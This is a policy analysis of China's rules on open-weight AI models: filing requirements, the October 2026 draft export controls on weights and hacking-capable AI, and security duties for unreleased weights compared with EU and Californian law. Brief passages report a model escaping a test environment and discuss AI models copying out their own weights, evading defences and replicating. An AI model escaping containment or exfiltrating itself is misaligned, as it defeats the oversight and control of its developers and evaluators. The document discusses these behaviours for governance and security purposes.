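A Chinese business that builds a chatbot on someone else's weights becomes a provider once it offers the chatbot to the mainland public. If a travel company wants a chatbot for its customers, for example, its obligations depend on how it gets the model and who will use it.

| What the travel company does | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Connects its app to a filed model through the developer's API | Registration with the local office of the CAC, and a notice in the app or on its product page with the model's name and number |
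| Runs downloaded weights that nobody has filed | A security assessment, an algorithm filing and a national generative AI filing, if the chatbot can shape public opinion |
| Downloads the weights of a filed model and runs them unchanged | Unclear: perhaps registration, perhaps a full filing |
| Uses downloaded weights only for its own staff | No filing |

The case is unclear because registration is available to apps that directly use a filed model's abilities through an API "or other means". The travel company could argue that running an exact copy of the model qualifies, but the developer filed a service with its own filters and monitoring, which the copy lacks. If the company also fine-tuned the weights, its model would differ from the filed one, and the regulator would have a stronger reason to ask for a full filing. The Mercedes assistant went through the national procedure even though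 it uses Skylark, a model from Douyin.

Under Article 7 of the Measures, the company must use a foundation model from a lawful source, whichever route it takes. Weights under a permissive licence should normally meet this requirement, but those whose licence forbids commercial use might not.

Section 6(a) of the 2024 TC260 guideline required a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model to use one that was already filed. Read literally, this prevented businesses from offering the public a chatbot based on unfiled weights, including foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The 2025 national standard, which now supports filing, has no such clause, though regulators may still prefer filed models when they review an application.

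Other parts of the system still favour filed models. Registration is lighter than a full filing, and businesses increasingly use it. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed a national filing in 2025 and 330 apps registered locally. In September and October 2026, registrations outnumbered filings by 224 to 133. By the end of October, a total of 955 apps had registered and 1,245 services had completed a filing.

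The standard also requires testers to check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be free of illegal or harmful content. A company that has only the weights cannot do this for the original training data. It could check its fine-tuning data and argue that the developer is responsible for the rest. A company using a filed model would have an easier case, because the developer would already have completed these checks.

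Eligibility for public subsidies can also depend on filing. Under its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area offers to refund up to half of what an organisation spends on using AI models, capped at 5 million yuan. The subsidy covers models that organisations run on their own systems, but the model service must have completed its filing with the central regulator. A company in the district may therefore be able to use an unfiled model internally and legally, but it would not qualify for the subsidy.

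### Guidance on open models

Chinese authorities have also discussed open models in documents that do not bind developers, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and other bodies published in September 2025. The framework categorizes AI risks and recommends responses. It includes the risk that flaws in a foundation model can spread to the products that others build on it, which is clearly relevant to open weights.

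More specific guidance may follow. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the standards body has begun drafting rules on the release and reuse of open models, and the planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems. This suggests officials want developers to keep sharing models, but under more supervision.

A finished standard on open releases would still have no obvious means of enforcement. The 2025 standard matters because providers must file their services, which gives the regulator a chance to check them. Someone who only uploads weights does not have to file, so the state would need to require a filing or make the standard mandatory by law. Such a law may be closer than it was, since Merits & Tree's July 2026 digest reports that the planning ministry wants to speed up work on an AI law.

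Observers disagree about what Xi Jinping promised in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the most prominent statement on the subject. Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Homeland Security Newswire describes this as encouragement "without conditions". Webster disagrees, because Xi next called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that remains secure and controllable. The phrase about open source also predates large language models, having appeared in China's 2017 AI development plan.

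Colville, in *AI Under Heaven—01*, also argues that Xi endorsed the idea of open source without guaranteeing that developers could keep publishing frontier models. He notes that state media used the same phrase in March about AI chip design. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* interprets the speech similarly but still expects China to stay open for now. The speech makes a sudden ban on open releases less likely, since a ban would embarrass Xi, but it gives developers no legal right to publish.

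### Openness by choice or by permission

One explanation for the gap in the filing rules is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to publish weights. Webster lists several benefits: Chinese models have spread into products around the world, developers who publish their models attract investors and talent, and the models' low prices put pressure on American companies. Publishing also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves, because others supply the computing power.

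Open models may also help China influence international rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links their spread to China's plans for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai the day before Xi's speech. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who calls this "using technology to carry rules". He expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept the technical standards that come with them. A filing requirement for weights would slow the spread of both.

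Another explanation is that Beijing doesn't need a written rule. Webster argues that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Large developers need the CAC's approval for their chat services, and the regulator could hold up the filing of their next product, so they have a strong reason to listen if an official asks them to delay a release. A university laboratory with no public service would be less exposed to this pressure, although it usually depends on the state for money.

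Webster's inference from the past releases is less secure because it depends on officials having known enough about each model to judge it. They may instead have left the decision to the companies, or learned what a model could do only after its release. Informal pressure also leaves little public evidence. Alibaba may have had purely commercial reasons for offering Qwen 4 only through an API, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had played a part.

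Webster thinks hacking is more likely than political dissent to change Beijing's mind. Dissidents would need expensive hardware to run the best models, and they would still have to reach people through platforms the state monitors closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more direct threat. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, who expects that China may come to see models with abilities like those of Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

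If Beijing reached that conclusion about a particular model, it could probably prevent the release, provided it found out in time. The filing rules would not alert it in time, because a developer can publish weights without telling the CAC. The safety assessment for the developer's chat app might come after the weights are released, and it would not measure hacking ability.

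## China's October 2026 plan to control exports of model weights

Chinese companies may now have to notify the government before they publish the weights of their largest models. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which requires companies to register before they export any of 40 listed technologies. This requirement took effect the same day. The announcement also includes a draft that would ban the export of some of these technologies and require a licence for the rest.

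Twenty-three of the 40 technologies concern AI, and they include model weights. The draft would add them to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China has revised regularly since 2001. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted AI technologies. The proposed rules are separate from China's filing system, which covers public AI services inside the country.

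Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). By July 2026, regulators and the main Chinese AI companies were discussing tiered export controls on frontier models, including their weights, according to reports cited in Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*.

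### What already applies

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register on the Ministry of Commerce's online platform before they export anything on the list. The ministry explained the duty in a question-and-answer statement, which IT Home reprinted under the title *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A company has to register if:

- it transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad
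- it licenses technology in China for use abroad
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China
- the ministry specifies some other case.

JT&N gives model weights as an example of technology licensed for use abroad. A company in Beijing that licenses a listed model to a bank in Singapore, for the bank to run on its own servers, must register now but does not yet need an export licence. A company must also register if its export had begun but not finished by 16 October, for example if it signed such a contract in September and still has to deliver the weights.

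The case about foreign control resembles Meta's December 2025 deal to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the new rules would let Beijing stop similar deals through export controls.

Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), they must give details of themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. The ministry wants this information to learn what companies plan to export and to guard against risks. The ministry's statement does not require them to wait for approval after registering, and ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty.

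The ministry also has a stronger power that doesn't depend on the draft. Under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, it can temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves (Mondaq describes the provision). It could therefore try to block the export of a particular dangerous model before the new catalogue is ready, if it learned of the model in time. Registration could give it that warning if the duty covers public releases.

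### Which models the draft covers

The entry on large models covers their core technology. This includes weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights.
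- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The compute threshold is the same as in California's SB 53. According to ChinaTalk, it would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one fifth of the threshold.

Kimi K3 and some of Alibaba's Qwen models already exceed the parameter threshold. This threshold also covers mixture-of-experts models that a compute threshold can miss, such as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time.

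The number of parameters is also a design choice, as ChinaTalk points out, so a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion. That would put the developer at a disadvantage if larger models turned out to be much better. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

The top-ten condition is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, but the ministries don't specify which ranking to use. Leaderboards often rank models differently, so a model might place eighth on one and fifteenth on another. On a literal reading, a model could need a licence because it is unusually safe or efficient to train.

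According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing by the international law firm Akin, the ranking that counts is the one at the time of export. This could favour publishing a model's weights on the first day, which is the riskier way to release it, because there may be no public ranking yet. Testers would have time to rank the model if the developer offered it through an API for two months before publishing the weights. The ministries could close this gap by counting the developer's own test results.

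### Cyber abilities and sensitive data

Other entries depend on a model's capabilities or training data. The ones that matter most for open weights, as Akin and JT&N describe them, are as follows.

| Technology | Proposed status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code or changes it to avoid detection | Prohibited | Meets set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
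| AI agents for highly sensitive settings, such as defence or core government systems | Prohibited | High performance |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | The model provides a service after this training |
| Large models trained on China's "important data" | Restricted | The same, with exceptions for small amounts and for lawfully public data |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Meets set benchmarks |
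| AI agents that plan tasks, use tools or work together | Restricted | Meets set performance levels |

Core data is information whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or public order, as Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Important data is a less sensitive category. Both entries can apply even if the data never leaves China, because they cover models trained on it.

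A developer can use some important data without a licence under that entry if the data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total training data, does not substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technology in the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's output. The developer must also take security measures. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 0.1% is 30 billion tokens, or the text of more than 200,000 books.

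Developers may find it hard to check whether they meet this limit. According to Mondaq, China has defined important data in detail only for some industries, with the car industry furthest ahead. A developer that collected its training text from the web might not know which documents count as important data, though it could rely on the exception for lawfully public data.

The Straits Times describes the draft as covering models trained on important data that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Akin and JT&N treat the data, size and ranking criteria as separate entries, and JT&N stresses that the data exceptions do not exempt a model from the other entries. On that reading, a model trained entirely on public text would need a licence if it had 2 trillion parameters.

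### Whether developers must register a public upload

None of the registration cases mentions uploading weights to a public site such as Hugging Face. The argument that an upload is still covered starts with the licence, which for most open-weight models lets people in any country use the model, so the developer is licensing technology in China for use abroad.

The registration form offers some support. ChinaTalk found that it has a question about the specific circumstances of exports that companies make without a contract, and suggests that this may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group. A sale or a paid licence would normally have a contract, so the ministry must expect some other kind of export. But it might have included the question only because of transfers between a parent company and its foreign subsidiary.

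The ministry's statement is stronger evidence that publishing weights is an export, because it includes open-sourcing among the technology exports that could receive an automatic licence under the new catalogue. However, that passage concerns the draft, and the ministry has not explicitly applied it to registration.

There are arguments against applying the controls to weights released free to everyone. When China revised the catalogue in 2025, the ministry defined a technology export as a transfer from China to abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, according to HK01's *商務部：限制出口電池正極材料製備等技術* (2025). A developer that gives its weights away has no trading partner. It also cannot name the recipient on the form, because it doesn't know who will download the model.

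A developer might also rely on the draft's exclusion of AI technology that is already public. It could publish the weights on a Chinese site first, then argue that the copy it uploads to Hugging Face is public technology. If this worked, any developer could avoid the rule. But a regulator would probably treat the first upload as the export, since people abroad can usually download from Chinese sites too.

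I think the plan is better read as requiring a developer to register before it publishes the weights of a listed model, but nobody can be certain until the ministry confirms this. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register. Registering costs little, so a cautious developer would do it anyway.

Even on this reading, the state might get very little warning. The ministry's statement sets no minimum time between registration and export, so a developer could register and upload the weights on the same day. The form also covers the recipient and use of a technology, so officials would learn little from it about whether a model can help someone attack a hospital network.

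### The automatic licence for open releases

Under the draft, how a company supplies a restricted model to people abroad affects whether it needs a licence and which kind. The table combines the ministry's statement with JT&N's analysis.

| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail |
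| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights that a foreign customer runs itself | Ordinary licence |
| As newly published open weights | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |

The official stages of getting an ordinary licence can last nine weeks, not counting negotiations with the foreign customer. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, sets out the steps. A company must apply to the local commerce authorities before it starts substantive negotiations. The commerce authorities and the local science authorities then have 30 business days to decide. If they agree, the company can negotiate and sign a contract, then apply for the licence itself, which takes up to 15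 more business days.

An open release would fit badly into this procedure because there is nobody to negotiate with. The ministry promises an automatic licence instead and says that companies will "basically" be able to export as soon as they file. The state news agency Xinhua repeats the promise in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

The ministry has not said whether it could refuse an automatic licence. Under World Trade Organization import licensing rules, "automatic" means that authorities approve every application. If the ministry means the same, the licence would give it notice of a release but no power to stop one. If officials can hold an application while they examine the model, the licence is an ordinary one with a faster procedure.

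Colville asks whether the system will be little more than extra paperwork or a new way to control Chinese open-source AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that he told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice. He also expected the new requirements to delay or prevent some partnerships in which foreign cloud companies host the strongest Chinese open models.

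Those partnerships should become easier once the weights are public. Suppose the new catalogue is in force and a developer in Hangzhou publishes a 2.4-trillion-parameter model under an automatic licence. The next day, an American cloud company could download the model and offer it to customers without involving the Chinese authorities, because the weights would be public technology. The developer would still need an ordinary licence to sell that company its unpublished training code, and a new automatic licence to publish an improved version of the model, since those weights would not be public yet.

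### Whether the ban could stop a dangerous general model

The automatic licence would be available only for restricted technologies, as Akin confirms. A company cannot export a prohibited technology at all, whether it sells it or gives it away. If a general model fell under a prohibited entry, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights for download worldwide.

The entry on malicious code is the most likely to apply. Colville describes it as covering AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments and copying itself. A sufficiently capable general model might do all of this without special training. The ministry wants to keep these abilities from non-state actors who might attack infrastructure or government systems, and that reasoning also applies to general models.

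A developer would reply that the entry covers hacking tools. General models have their own entry, which restricts their export but does not ban it, and the ministries probably would not have promised automatic licences for open models if they meant to ban the best ones. JT&N also thinks the authorities' classification of a system may depend on whether it is designed mainly for a sensitive use. The developer could add that its model refuses to write malicious code, but this is a weak argument when users can remove the refusals.

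If a model met the conditions of both entries, the ban should prevail. JT&N makes the same point about important data, where an exception under one entry does not exempt a model from another. By that logic, an automatic licence for a large model would not permit its export if the weights contained a prohibited hacking ability.

The line between the cyber entries is also hard to apply to a single set of weights. The draft restricts AI that finds vulnerabilities but prohibits AI that turns them into certain kinds of attack. A security company could put these functions in separate products, but a general model usually has both. GLM-5.3, for example, has built working attacks from published Firefox security fixes. Whether such a model is restricted or prohibited would depend on how well it performs and which systems it could attack.

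The developer would first judge whether the ban covers its model, since exporters classify their own technology. A company that never tested its model's hacking ability might honestly conclude that the ban did not apply. Officials could disagree, but after an open release they could only punish the developer. The ban would work much better if the ministry required test results with every application for an automatic licence, but it has not proposed this.

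The ban might also cover API access. The ministry said companies could offer restricted large models abroad through APIs without a licence, but it did not say this about prohibited ones. A developer could argue that API access does not transfer the technology. That argument is reasonable for the weights, but customers of a prohibited hacking model would still receive the malicious code it wrote.

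### How Chinese developers responded

Three Chinese developers released their next models more cautiously in the month after the announcement. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in mid-November that Alibaba had presented the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it early that month. Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

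The timing is the main evidence that the draft caused these changes. The proposed ban also gives developers a clear reason to reduce their models' hacking abilities, because a model that falls below the limits for malicious code can still qualify for an automatic licence. But no company in Ding and Anderson's report cites the draft as its reason.

The plan has other possible explanations, including concerns about safety and security. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights in August, two months before the announcement. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to break into other companies' sites. In early November, China's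 planning ministry said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. American companies were also restricting their most capable hacking models.

Companies may also have known about the draft before 16 October. The ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, and regulators were reportedly discussing the export of weights with them in July. Developers may therefore have begun changing their models months before the announcement, which would help explain how Tencent could release a modified model about three weeks after it. Further training can weaken an ability in that time, but removing hacking material from the original training data means training the model again.

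The draft is a weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision. It offers an automatic licence for open releases and exempts weights that are public before the new catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before then. Alibaba did the opposite. It may have expected stricter final rules, wanted to avoid attention from regulators, or simply wanted customers to pay for its best model.

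Retraining may undo the changes to Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but no current method could eliminate the risk.

### Security or intellectual property

The Chinese government says the main reason for the AI controls is security. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's view that dangerous AI technologies could threaten all humanity if malicious groups obtained them. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology fits this explanation.

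The entry on large models looks more like protection of valuable technology. Worldwide usage and training efficiency measure commercial success, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The same announcement would also control the manufacture of advanced solar cells. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models and chip design as mainly about intellectual property, and those on training data and cyber abilities as mainly about state security.

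State media also present the plan as a way to keep technology in China. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say it should prevent the outflow of core technologies. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* blames American investment rules for pushing Chinese start-ups abroad, citing an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States.

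Chinese leaders do not sharply separate the two aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping linked the protection of intellectual property directly to national security. The ministry describes the revision as routine and says it targets no country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places it among China's efforts to limit transfers of technology it considers vital to competition with Washington.

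Neither aim explains why open releases would get such favourable treatment. A company would need an ordinary licence, which can take months, to send its weights to one known customer, but would get an automatic licence to release them to everyone. This is backwards for security, because the state can investigate a single customer but not the whole world, and it is also an odd way to protect intellectual property.

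The difference makes more sense if Beijing values the spread of Chinese models and mainly wants to protect what their developers keep secret. The draft would let a company decide whether to publish its weights, but it would control the export of unpublished training code even after the weights were public.

If this is the aim, officials who review an open release will have little reason to ask how dangerous the model is unless one of the cyber entries might apply. They could use the system differently later. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

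### Since the comment period closed

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. There was no sign of a final version by early December, and a Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer briefing posted on 3 December still calls the announcement a consultation draft. Companies therefore have to register listed exports, but the proposed bans and licences, including the automatic licence, do not apply yet.

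The last revision of the catalogue took about six and a half months from draft to adoption. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates the draft to 2 January 2025, and the ministries adopted the final version on 15 July. At the same pace, the ministries would adopt the AI controls in late April 2027. The government might move faster because AI is developing quickly, or more slowly because the AI entries contain many undefined terms.

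Developers may get no time to adjust. The ministries put the last revision into force the day they published it, in Announcement 28 of 2025. If they do the same again, a company planning to publish a 2-trillion-parameter model the next morning would need a licence. Whether it could still publish on time would depend on how automatic the licensing was.

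## Duties to keep unreleased weights secure

A thief who copies a model's weights can put them online, with the same effect as an open release, except that the developer never judged whether release was safe. EU and Californian law therefore require some developers to protect weights they have not published. China has no such rule for AI models, but its general laws on networks, data and trade secrets cover weights to some extent.

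These duties also apply to developers that intend to publish their weights. They control every copy until the release date, and they may keep stronger versions that they never publish.

### What it takes to protect weights

The American research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited a Meta model that leaked in early 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024.

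Weights attract thieves because whoever steals them avoids the cost of training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone who stole its weights would need only its architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file. If a developer limits the traffic leaving its servers to one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy out a model with 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which gives the security team time to notice. The developer cannot disconnect the servers completely, because a commercial model has to stay online for customers.

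RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
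| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Operations that the most capable agencies treat as a top priority |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, applies the same scale to research know-how. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and level 3 adds segmented networks, supplier checks and measures against insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and a company may need government help with some of these. The burden should be lighter for weights, because a developer can keep them in one place.

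Companies disclose only part of what they do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The controls were designed mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic's policy did not cover sophisticated insiders. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no company had stated it publicly. Work on level 5 is at an earlier stage. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes a task force that is building prototypes and trying to turn the level into a standard that companies can adopt.

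### What the EU and California require

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". According to the Act's *Recital 115*, developers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and should protect the model throughout its life where appropriate. Developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold normally have no such duty, even before release.

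The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives its signatories more detail in Commitment 6. A signatory first sets a "security goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure, but no access to the company. This description is close to RAND's level 3.

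The Code's definition of insiders covers spies, disgruntled employees and AI models that copy their own weights out. The Code doesn't name state hackers, but a signatory must account for any other attackers it expects, and a developer of one of the world's best models could hardly claim not to expect state hackers.

To meet its goal, a signatory must take measures such as these:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to a device outside the company's control
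- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- check at least every six months which people and software have access
- run background checks on staff and contractors who could read or alter the weights
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out
- test the defences through staged attacks and, if its own expertise is inadequate, outside reviews.

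A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. It can also strengthen its security in stages as a model becomes more capable during training.

California requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, but lets them choose the measures. The requirement is in section 22757.12(a)(7) of the act, which AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025).

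The act sets no minimum level of security, but a developer must follow its own framework. If the framework says that at most 50 employees can read the weights and 200 can, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A promise of "industry-standard security" would be much harder to enforce. The developer can also redact details that would help attackers, so outsiders may be unable to check a more specific promise. Staff who manage the risk of harmful weight theft could still report a breach to the attorney general under the act's whistleblower rules.

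Developers covered by both laws can write one framework for both, and METR, which evaluates frontier models, has published an example (METR, 2025). This could make the voluntary EU measures enforceable in California, because a company that copies the Code's security list into the framework it publishes under SB 53 violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow the list.

The three systems also differ on when the duty ends and when a developer must report a theft.

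| | EU, for signatories of the Code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must protect weights | Providers of systemic-risk models | Large frontier developers | Companies in general, under network and data laws |
| Minimum measures | The Code's list or equivalents | None | Depend on the importance of the computer system |
| End of the duty | Publication, secure deletion, or release of a stronger open model | Release of the weights | No rule specific to models |
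| Report of a theft | Within five days of learning of it | Only if it causes death or injury, normally within 15 days | Under general rules on data incidents |

### What Chinese law requires

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to protect them against intrusion and to prevent theft, leaks and alteration of their data. How much they must do depends on a five-grade scheme that ranks computer systems by the harm that damage to them would cause. The scheme covers a developer's training servers just as it covers a bank's servers. It has no test for whether a model stored on a system could help someone build a weapon.

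China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include weights. Companies must manage the security of their data and report security incidents. Stricter duties apply to "important data", but no general rule appears to classify weights as important data based on the model's capabilities.

Trade-secret law gives developers a reason to protect their weights but does not require them to. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids the theft of secret technical information, including by hacking, and serious cases are crimes. The law protects information only if it has commercial value and its owner has taken suitable steps to keep it secret. A developer that did not protect its weights might lose its claim against a thief, but it would not have broken this law. A developer may also give up the secret by publishing the weights.

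None of these laws sets security requirements specifically for model weights. The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, but it provides for state support and stronger oversight without specifying how developers must protect models. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 cover sending checkpoints abroad, but not the security of the servers that hold them.

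This gap matters more as Chinese developers start to withhold some weights and capabilities. Most of the frontier Chinese models that multipliercg knows about are fully open, so nobody needs to steal their weights. But Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen 4 private, and Tencent weakened Hy4's hacking abilities before publishing it. If Tencent still has the stronger version, Chinese law protects it much like any other valuable file.

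### From training to publication

Suppose a company that has signed the Code finishes training a systemic-risk model on 1 March and plans to publish the weights on 1 May. It must protect the weights during training and for the two months before publication.

The period before release can be the riskiest. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests, so testing could take a month or more. Testers need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which may be one that answers every request, so more people than usual have access to the company's most dangerous files. If someone stole that version during testing, it could spread before anyone knew what the model could do, and the company could no longer respond to the test results by withholding the weights.

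On 1 May the duty ends for the published version. The company probably still has other versions, which need different levels of protection. Early checkpoints are usually weaker than the published model, so a thief would gain nothing from them. A version without refusals also adds little, because anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from the published weights. However, if the company removed hacking material from the training data and retrained the model, the original version may have abilities that the published one lacks. The company needs to protect those weights until it securely deletes them.

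Under the Code, a developer that publishes one version of a model probably still has to protect the versions it withholds. The Code requires protection until the model's "parameters are made publicly available for download", which a developer might read as ending the duty for the whole model once one version is published. But the glossary says that "model" refers to the relevant versions, as the context requires, and the security measures concern "unreleased" parameters. The developer's reading would also let it publish a weak version and stop protecting the strongest one. SB 53 should lead to the same result, because the withheld version consists of different weights that the developer has not released.

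Neither SB 53 nor the Code clearly covers the official download page after release. SB 53's security requirement covers only unreleased weights, and the Code's security commitment has ended by then. An attacker who replaced the files on that page with a backdoored copy could compromise everyone who downloaded it later. The AI Office could argue that Article 55 still requires adequate protection because the article has no end date, but a signatory would respond that its security commitment under the Code has ended.

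### When a stronger open model ends the duty

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free.

Suppose a company sells access to a closed model, A, which it trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On 1 June a competitor publishes the weights of B, a systemic-risk model that beats A at everything. From that day the Code no longer requires the company to protect A. The company doesn't have to notify the AI Office first, and there is no transition period. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If that gap persists and open models catch up in other dangerous areas too, the duty to protect even a leading closed model could end within about seven months.

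This makes sense for theft of A, since a criminal who wants a capable model can download B. But the company is probably training A's successor, A2, on the same network, and the duty still applies to A2 because it is stronger than B. If the company relaxes its security around A, an attacker could get into the network in June and wait until A2 is ready in September. A careful company would keep the same protections for both models, and most would want to protect A for commercial reasons anyway.

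The exemption is harder to justify for sabotage, which Commitment 6 also covers. An attacker might secretly alter A so that it writes flawed code for the banks that use it, and B's existence would not protect those banks. SB 53 has no such exemption, and its requirement explicitly covers unauthorised modification as well as transfer. A company can write the EU exemption into its Californian framework, but the framework must still describe how the company secures A's weights.

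The Code also does not explain how to judge whether a model is inferior. Suppose A is worse than B at hacking and on general tests but better at biology. The company might claim the exemption because A is weaker overall. The Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models is much stricter, because it compares benchmark scores for each risk and requires a safety margin. Since signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, the better reading is that A must be weaker in every dangerous area. The glossary does specify that the comparison is between single versions, so a company cannot combine one open model's skill at biology with another's skill at hacking to show that A is weaker.

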